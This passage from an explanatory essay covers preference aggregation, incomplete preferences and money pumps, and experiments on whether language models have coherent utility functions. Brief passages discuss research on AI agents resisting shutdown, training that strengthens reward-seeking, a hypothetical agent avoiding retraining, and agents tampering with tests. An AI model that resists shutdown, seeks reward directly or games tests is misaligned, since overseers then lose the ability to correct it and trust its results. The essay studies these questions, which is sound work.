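Critch and Russell keep the Pareto principle and give up the fixed weights. They look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning those that no other policy could improve on for one member without making things worse for another, where each member judges by their own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are initial weights wᵢ such that, after every history, it chooses actions to maximise

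Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far) × Eᵢ[uᵢ]

Pᵢ is the probability that member i gave to those observations, given the agent's actions, and Eᵢ is that member's updated expectation. The agent thus evaluates each member's utility with that member's own world-model and gives more weight to members who predicted the observations better.

Suppose two members start with weights of 0.5 each, and the agent observes something to which one gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Multiplying each member's weight by their probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which we rescale to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to one. If the same thing happens again, with the same probabilities, the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. In the cake example, seeing a red cake changes equal weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so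 the robot gives it all to Alice.

In the proof, the members can randomise between policies, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]. This sum is also the expected utility of one imaginary agent, which believes that a hidden coin was flipped at the outset, with probability w₁ of heads. If the coin landed heads, the world works as the first member thinks and the first member's utility counts, and if it landed tails, the same is true of the second member. The agent updates its belief about the coin by Bayes's rule, and this update is the change in weights. The group therefore has a single utility function, but one that depends on an imaginary fact about whose view of the world is true.

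When the members have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula. When their beliefs differ, an agent acting for them should let facts that neither member cares about, such as the colour of the cake, influence whom it favours. This pattern would be odd in a network, and a fairly distinctive sign of subagents with different world-models.

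The theorem requires that the members know one another's beliefs beforehand and still disagree. Real people would usually change their minds somewhat on learning this. The members must also keep to the policy after it has settled their bets, even though Bob, facing a red cake, would gain by breaking the agreement. Critch and Russell wrote the paper partly in the hope that countries would share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and enforcement would be a serious problem there.

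### When a group wants to be fair

Even members who agree on every probability may reject a weighted sum of their utilities because it can neglect one of them entirely. For example, one AI might want paperclips and another staples, with each needing most of the available material. A merged AI with equal weights would pursue the goal that was more likely to succeed. If the chances were 51% for staples and 49% for paperclips, the AI that wanted paperclips would get nothing, so it would refuse to merge if it knew this beforehand.

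Scott Garrabrant's *geometric rationality* replaces the sum with a product. Each member's utility lies between 0 and 1, and the group ranks lotteries by the geometric average of its members' expected utilities, which for two members with equal weights is

G(L) = √( E[u₁] × E[u₂] )

Suppose one indivisible prize can go to either of two members, giving utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both outcomes score zero. Tossing a coin for the prize gives each member an expected utility of one half, so the toss scores 0.5 and the group strictly prefers it to either outcome. No expected-utility maximiser can have this preference, because a lottery's expected utility never exceeds that of its best outcome. The preference also violates independence, which requires the group to remain indifferent between the two outcomes when each is mixed half and half with (0, 1). Mixing (1, 0) with (0, 1) gives the coin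 toss, which the group prefers to (0, 1), the result of mixing (0, 1) with itself.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and they would choose Boston because he cares more. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They now plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. These numbers fit the story:

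| | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.224 | 0.60 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.80 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.528 | 1.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.520 | 1.20 |

If California is not a possibility, moving to Boston instead of Atlanta multiplies Bob's expected utility by five and cuts Alice's by 40%. If California is a possibility, the same move raises Bob's by only about 10% and cuts Alice's by 12%. Unlike the sum, the product of their expected utilities responds to these proportional changes.

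The two rules also depend on different features of the members' utility scales. Multiplying one member's utilities by a positive constant leaves the product's ranking unchanged, so the couple need not decide how Alice's units compare with Bob's. Adding a constant can change the ranking, so someone has to choose the zero points. A weighted sum's ranking is unaffected by added constants but depends on the relative units.

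For any one set of options, the lottery that maximises the product also maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with each member's weight inversely proportional to their expected utility from that lottery. In the table, Alice's weight is 1.67 times Bob's when the choice is between Atlanta and Boston, and 2.41 times his when California is also possible. Unlike Critch and Russell's weights, which depend on what the agent has seen, these depend on what might have happened instead.

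### Is independence worth keeping?

A group that breaks independence could be exploited if it ignores past tosses when it chooses. Suppose the coin lands and Alice is due to get the prize. Such a group would prefer another toss to giving her the prize, and would pay a small fee for one. The same would be true after every toss, so the group could go on paying until it ran out of money.

A group can avoid this by sticking to the plan it made before the first toss. *On The Independence Axiom* recounts Peter Hammond's 1988 result that two conditions together imply independence. *Dynamic consistency* means that an agent carries out its plans, and *consequentialism* means that its later choices depend only on what can still happen. An agent that satisfies dynamic consistency but not consequentialism can violate independence without paying for the same thing twice. Decision theorists call this *resolute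 choice*. In Garrabrant's example, after the job falls through, the couple turn down an offer to switch to Boston because they still count the chance Bob had of getting California.

One way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. If "Atlanta after missing out on California" can have a different utility from plain "Atlanta", one utility function can fit the couple's choices. This works, but it comes close to the trick with Dennett's lectern, since a sufficiently detailed description of outcomes can make almost any choice look consistent. The defence is more convincing if the couple really care about how they reached a result.

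A second reply is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than the plan for Atlanta would. Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is available, which is plausible for a decision as large as where to live. A third reply is that the couple's rule is a procedure for settling disputes and shouldn't count as a preference. But a single mind with competing wishes could follow the same procedure, and its choices would then seem to express its preferences.

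*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses proposals to give an AI a utility function that combines the wishes of all humanity. It argues against adding a term for equality because the axioms are more trustworthy than intuitions about how to distribute utility. The geometric group satisfies the Pareto principle but not independence. For someone who finds the coin toss obviously fairer than either of its results, Harsanyi's theorem is a reason to doubt the independence axiom.

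### A committee with vetoes

Independence governs how a group ranks gambles, but a group can also violate completeness, the requirement that it rank every pair of options, when no gambles are involved. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. David's utilities are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. John's are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them vetoes any switch between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

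The pair has no utility function over toppings, even if we treat a missing preference as a tie. Mushroom would then have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would be equal, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth had argued four years earlier, in "Why Subagents?", that a committee like this need not be exploitable, and that any system that nobody can exploit is equivalent to such a committee. With finitely many options, the construction gives each member a utility for every option, so that the system prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. This explains how a system's preferences can depend on its history. For example, the pair keeps whichever of anchovy and mushroom it starts with. A financial market's behaviour similarly depends on which traders have become rich. Like a logarithmic pool, the construction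 doesn't show that the members exist as separate parts of the system.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, connect such groups with Harsanyi's. When preferences may be incomplete, a set of weighted sums of the members' utilities replaces Harsanyi's single sum. The group prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on every sum in the set. Harsanyi's case is a set with only one sum. A committee with vetoes is at the opposite extreme, because one sum gives all the weight to David and another gives it all to John.

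### Does incompleteness cost anything?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the theorems many AI safety writers cite proves their claim that a capable agent will come to maximise expected utility because it would otherwise waste resources. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with waste. *Dutch book* arguments, which show that someone can make an agent with inconsistent probabilities accept a sure loss, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

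The remaining arguments are *money-pump* arguments. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines these as arguments that an agent who violated some requirement but was otherwise rational would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence assume completeness.

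The money pump for completeness uses the difference between indifference and a *preferential gap*. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Let A be the egg with the dollar, A⁻ the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A, it might trade A for B and then B for A⁻, losing a dollar.

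The agent does not have to do this. Under a policy Thornley proposes, it avoids the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent would keep the album when offered A⁻. It has no preference between the album and A⁻, so following the policy never requires it to act against its preferences.

The pizza committee doesn't need this policy, because its members veto the first exchange. But if the pair holds mushroom, John's refusal to exchange it for anchovy means they miss any later chance to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members should sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni.

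Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and get at most one offer. If they start with mushroom, there is a 20% chance they can trade it for anchovy. If they start with anchovy, there is an 80% chance they can trade it for pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
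| Both give up their vetoes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his, and David gives up his with probability 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The simple contract makes David worse off. The randomised contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a group prefers one option to another but cannot compare either with a third. If no three options fit this pattern, treating incomparable options as ties gives a utility function. On this view, incomplete preferences are unstable, and Wentworth retracts his earlier claim.

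Petersen (2023) disagrees in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The vetoing pair in the pizza example considers only one exchange at a time. If the pair knew it would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it could plan to accept both, because both members prefer the final result. Petersen proposes that an agent choose, from the plans that are acceptable now, any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and need not complete its preferences.

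In practice, a committee seldom knows what offers it will get. If taking anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni with probability p, the plan to accept both is worth 1 + 2p to John, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. When p is below one half, the plan makes him worse off on average, so refusing anchovy is not a mistake by the committee's standards. A planner with a model of the possible offers can make this calculation, but it needs a way to compare gambles.

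Choosing under uncertainty is less straightforward with incomplete preferences than with complete ones. Suppose an agent has no preference between an egg and an album, even if a dollar is added to either. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. The agent has no preference between the boxes' actual contents, however the coin landed. But the first box offers the same chances of an egg or an album as the second, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must therefore choose the first box. A committee whose members compare expected utilities would also choose it, because it has a higher expected utility for every member.

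### How much incompleteness survives planning?

Critch and Russell's geometric argument narrows the disagreement between Petersen and his opponents. If the committee may randomise, any plan that no other plan beats for every member maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The randomised pizza contract does so when David's utility counts twice as much as John's, but no weights make keeping both vetoes the best plan. A committee that plans well therefore acts like some utility maximiser in any one situation. It may still act like a different one in the next situation, and a small improvement to an option may not change its choice.

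Petersen calls the worry that this freedom disappears over time *trammelling*. He replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay all along. For agents that don't know what choices are coming, he proves that no completion occurs if no new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits completion if they do. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent has merely done all its trammelling at the first step, when it picks a plan.

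The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that do not resist being shut down. An agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown would have no reason to spend resources to bring about either one. Petersen's theorems show that such an agent need not waste resources, but not that its gaps will last. The agent may have no reason to protect a gap, because acquiring a preference would not lead it to choose anything that it now considers worse. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is also more persuasive when applied to training, which could reward a short-sighted agent for choosing as if its preferences were complete, without the agent considering a contract.

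### Coalitional agency

All these rules assume that the group knows what its members want. If the group has to ask them, members can gain under a weighted sum by exaggerating. For example, a hungry subagent could multiply its reported utilities by ten and win every decision. A rule is called *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is each member's best strategy.

In a 2025 post on a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, Richard Ngo, who co-authored the theory of logarithmic pools, proposed *coalitional agency*, in which incentive compatibility is central. A scale-free theory should describe a subagent, a whole mind and a group of people in the same way. Ngo would build an agent out of subagents that trade in prediction markets to form its beliefs, bid in auctions to choose its actions and vote to settle its values. He aims to combine ideas from active inference with ideas close to geometric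 rationality.

Suppose the subagents bid for control of the next hour, which is worth 5 units of some currency to the hungry one, 3 to the sleepy one and 2 to the playful one. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if each subagent bids its true value, the hungry one wins and pays 3. If the sleepy one bid 6 instead, it would win but pay 5 for something worth 3 to it. The hungry one wouldn't gain by bidding less, because its own bid doesn't set the price it pays. Bidding the true value is therefore the best strategy in a single auction, though a subagent with a limited budget for a series of auctions may gain by bidding less.

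Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, every voting rule that does not use chance either gives one voter complete control or sometimes rewards dishonest votes. To avoid both problems, a vote on an agent's values would need to involve chance, payments or some restriction on what the group's members may want.

So far, economists have proved theorems about particular auctions and votes, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo have proved theorems about pooling probabilities in a single step. No theorem yet shows that an agent combining markets, auctions and votes would act coherently over time, or that it would outperform an ordinary utility maximiser. The proposal also doesn't specify what the currency would be inside a neural network. If successful subagents accumulated it, their influence would grow, much as the weights in Critch and Russell's theorem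 shift towards better predictors. The agent's priorities would then depend on its history.

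## Do trained networks behave like utility maximisers?

Whether a network contains one agent or several, some utility function always makes its behaviour as a whole fit the economists' model of a utility maximiser. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. For any policy that never acts at random, we can give a history of observations and actions a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets 1 every time, and no other policy can do better. By this standard, a robot that twitches in circles is a perfect utility maximiser. If a policy does act at random, we can count its random numbers among its observations and use the same construction.

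Even a simple reward function can make any policy that always takes the same action in the same state optimal. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, the function only has to give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other.

The claim that a network maximises utility is informative only if the utility function is simpler than the behaviour, concerns outcomes and predicts new choices. A ranking of outcomes can meet these conditions. Recording an arbitrary choice from each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits, while recording a ranking of the 500 outcomes takes only about 3,767. A ranking that fits nearly all of a network's choices is therefore a real discovery about the network.

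### What can a reward express?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which goals this is true for. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility u, and a designer can set the reward at each step to the change in u. However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

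Designers normally use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that this requires a fifth axiom. Suppose an experience t comes before one of two possible futures, A or B. The preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. What has already happened can therefore lower the stakes of what comes next but cannot reverse the preference. With this axiom, the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is

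u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Some simple goals violate the axiom. Suppose a mouse walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red lever and a blue lever, and its owner wants it to use a different colour in each room. "Red, then blue" must earn more total reward than "red, then red", so blue must give more reward than red in the second room. But "blue, then red" must also earn more than "blue, then blue", so red must give more reward than blue there. No Markov reward can do both unless the mouse's observation in the second room includes which lever it pulled in the first. The example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which also provides efficient algorithms for deciding whether a reward can express a given task.

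Caution is another such goal. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores the agent's behaviour by the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The best choice depends on the first reward, so an agent that sees only its current situation cannot make it.

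Skalse and Abate prove a general version. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal, because training seldom finds the best policy. If the discount rate is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all possible histories in the same order, the total return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious about its total return by applying a nonlinear function to that return. A single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, much as in Harsanyi's theorem, so it cannot express the goal of raising whichever of safety and speed is currently lower. No single reward can express "always remain able to return to the start" in every environment, because whether the agent can return depends on the environment.

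These theorems limit the goals a designer can specify with a simple reward, but not the preferences a trained network might have, since the preferences of a network with memory can depend on the order of events. Researchers have to examine networks' choices to find out whether they have utility functions.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 that included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

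They then fitted a *random utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model predicts

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the language model should pick the first outcome 76% of the time.

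The largest models gave cyclic preferences for fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas a model that answered at random would do so for a quarter of all triples. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices better. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

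The researchers also tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They compared the utility they had fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and found that the gap shrank as models became more capable, including when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for instance in an election. The axioms don't require this, because the fitted utilities measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure which gambles it accepts. For example, a model could pick $101 over $100 every time without being willing to risk much for the extra dollar.

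GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fit the standard model less well, because they followed a hyperbolic curve. A hyperbolic discounter might, for example, divide the value of a payment by one plus the delay in months. It prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12, because 8.6 is more than 7.7. A year later, when the same payments are due in a month and immediately, it prefers the $100, because 100 is more than 60. No fixed utility function over dated payments fits both choices.

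Newer models also have coherent rankings. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices on average and 89% in the worst case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1 for a range of open and frontier models. The same models scored lowest on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that adding a third option not change how a model compares the first two.

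### Indifference, order and wording

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same countries using two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when the scale forced it to lean one way, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when the scale had a neutral midpoint.

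Indifference is compatible with a utility function, because two outcomes can have the same utility, but a forced choice can turn ties into a ranking. Khan and colleagues did not recompute the exchange rates, and indifference between equal numbers of lives would not explain a model that chose one life over nine. However, an exchange rate of ten to one need not come from such choices, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated the rates from fitted curves of the form a × log N + b, where N is the number of lives. When a is small, a mild preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate. For example, if a is 0.2 for both countries, a difference of only 0.46 in b gives a rate of ten to one. With variances of 1, the model would then pick one country over the other 63% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

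The order of the options can also affect the answer. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they found that averaging over both orders made the utility model fit much better.

That explanation works less well for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which measured how training on different mixtures of opinions changed a model's agreement with statements. Reversing the order of the answers usually reversed the direction of the measured change. An experimenter who used only one order could therefore report a change in values that was mostly a change in how the model responds to answer positions. Averaging the two orders would cancel at least part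 of this effect.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or placed the questions after long software logs. Khan and colleagues found that changes in format often shifted survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Both findings can be true because opinion surveys mostly ask about options with similar utilities, whose order can change more easily. A list that includes both a kayak and a devastating asteroid impact also has large differences in utility, which keep the overall ranking stable even if similar options change places.

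In many moral dilemmas, neither option is clearly better. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of choices between moral principles. The sets differed in the seriousness of the situation and the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only eight of those also met a stricter standard, which required the model to choose the same way at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 produced six of those eight, and 10 of its 12 sets fitted a ranking. No model had a consistent ranking in all 12.

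### One noisy ranking or several?

Inconsistent choices can come from one ranking with noise or from several rankings. Suppose a mouse's network picks one of three rankings at random each time it chooses:

- cheese, nap, wheel
- nap, wheel, cheese
- wheel, cheese, nap

Each ranking is transitive, but the mouse picks cheese over a nap, a nap over the wheel, and the wheel over cheese, each two times in three. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with rankings in place of voters.

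Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for mixtures of preference orderings in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, possible victims of a runaway car, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. If the utilities of all items are equally noisy, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

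This is compatible with a single ranking of the kind Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 3. The model then predicts that A is chosen over B 96% of the time, B over C 57% of the time, and A over C only 63% of the time. Cycles are stronger evidence against a single ranking, because no choice of averages and variances in that model can produce them. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B was asked whom to sacrifice. It tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

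A mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The number of rankings needed varied with the model and the subject. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, was enough to describe its comparisons about the runaway car, but about three were needed for jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, almost five were needed for the car, although the fitting method is less reliable with that many.

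Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model is a "parliament of thoughts". Their mixture is a linear pool, one of the pooling rules discussed earlier, in which one member decides each time. But several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, which don't depend on anyone's values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The extra rankings may therefore reflect confusion about particular items. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together.

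### Do preferred outcomes motivate a model?

A utility maximiser should work harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prompts.

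| Difference between the two prompts | Version expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to make an effort | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | No cause | 59.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could do better when prompted to, and that the judges could detect the improvement. The last row shows that the sponsor's cause could affect a model's work, at least when safety training had probably taught the model to avoid that cause.

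The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case the promised outcome gave them no reason to try harder. The experiment therefore shows that a utility function fitted to one kind of question may not predict another kind of behaviour, but not that the preferences are unreal. Other researchers, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

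### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail in this way. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes mostly cancel out when averaged.

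For multiple-choice questions, the average answer is the logarithmic pool of the probabilities from separate runs. Suppose the right answer is "eat", and two runs give the probabilities of the sleepy and playful subagents from the earlier example. Each run has an error of 0.36 nats. The pool's error is 0.05 nats and the remaining 0.31 is variance, so the incoherence is 0.31/0.36, or 0.86.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included repairing software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

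| Change | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with noisy results |
| Larger network imitating the optimiser | Rose |
| Larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several attempts | Fell |

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but difficulty does not fully explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much less consistent than the shorter ones and about equally accurate. In the optimiser experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

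Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that variance builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and that a system acting in the world often cannot undo its actions. They also point out that almost no dynamical systems are optimisers of a fixed loss, but this last argument is weak by itself because training does not select systems at random.

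Variable results are also compatible with a fixed goal. On a task with a single pass-or-fail test, a model that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore p. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time has an incoherence of 0.8, and one that reaches it 20% of the time has 0.2. The first mouse could be a Boltzmann agent that always wants cheese but sometimes chooses a worse action. Conversely, a consistent mistake may come from a false belief, like the pizza drone's faulty map, or from a lack of ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out.

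Incoherence is also only the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.2 to 0.02 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1. Its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.83, although both kinds of error fall. Someone worried about accidents or wrong goals would need to know the two amounts separately.

Finally, the tasks had clear right answers, so the results provide little evidence about models whose training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They worry that when people specify an objective badly, the second part will dominate as models become more capable. A model that reliably pursues a badly specified objective would have low incoherence.

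### Is reward the thing a network pursues?

If a network fully maximised its training objective, it would behave as though the reward were its utility function, at least in the situations it trained on. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 post, "Reward is not the optimization target", that this gives no reason to expect the network to have reward as its goal. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. That computation might make the network approach cheese on sight, for example, and it need not represent the reward.

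Suppose the mouse's cage also has a button that delivers the maximum reward. If the mouse never presses it during training, the reward can't reinforce pressing it. A cleverer mouse that already wants cheese might work out what the button does and still leave it alone, because it foresees that pressing the button would retrain it to want button presses.

This shows that training on reward does not automatically produce a desire for reward, though such a desire may still be common. The experiments with o3 suggest that training can strengthen reward-seeking, but they did not replicate in Olmo 3, which fits Turner's view that training need not have this effect.

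The argument also depends on the training method. Some systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, learn to predict reward and search for the actions with the highest predicted total. Their designers made predicted reward part of how these systems choose. But the systems maximise their own predictions, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

Both sides can agree that enough training with enough exploration makes a network act, in familiar situations, much as if it wanted reward. They disagree about what it will do when the usual causes of reward no longer produce it, or when something else does. A utility function fitted only to the training situations cannot settle that disagreement.

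### Where does the utility model help?

The utility model predicts best when a language model chooses between clearly different outcomes and the question format stays the same. Under these conditions, a few hundred utility values predict thousands of new answers. The utility model is also a reasonable first guess at how an agent trained by reinforcement learning will behave in conditions similar to its training.

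When the options are close in utility, the utility model needs additions, such as a variance for each outcome, a term for the order of the options or a mixture of rankings. If behaviour depends on who is judging, the utility function must too. Each addition makes it easier to fit past choices, so the fair test is whether it improves predictions of choices that the researcher didn't use to fit the model.

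Describing a network as a utility maximiser adds nothing if the utility function needs a separate entry for every wording of a question, because the function is then just a list of the network's answers. The description also adds little if the measured preferences don't affect the behaviour being studied. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will tamper with its tests learns more by changing what tampering would achieve than by asking the agent to rank outcomes.
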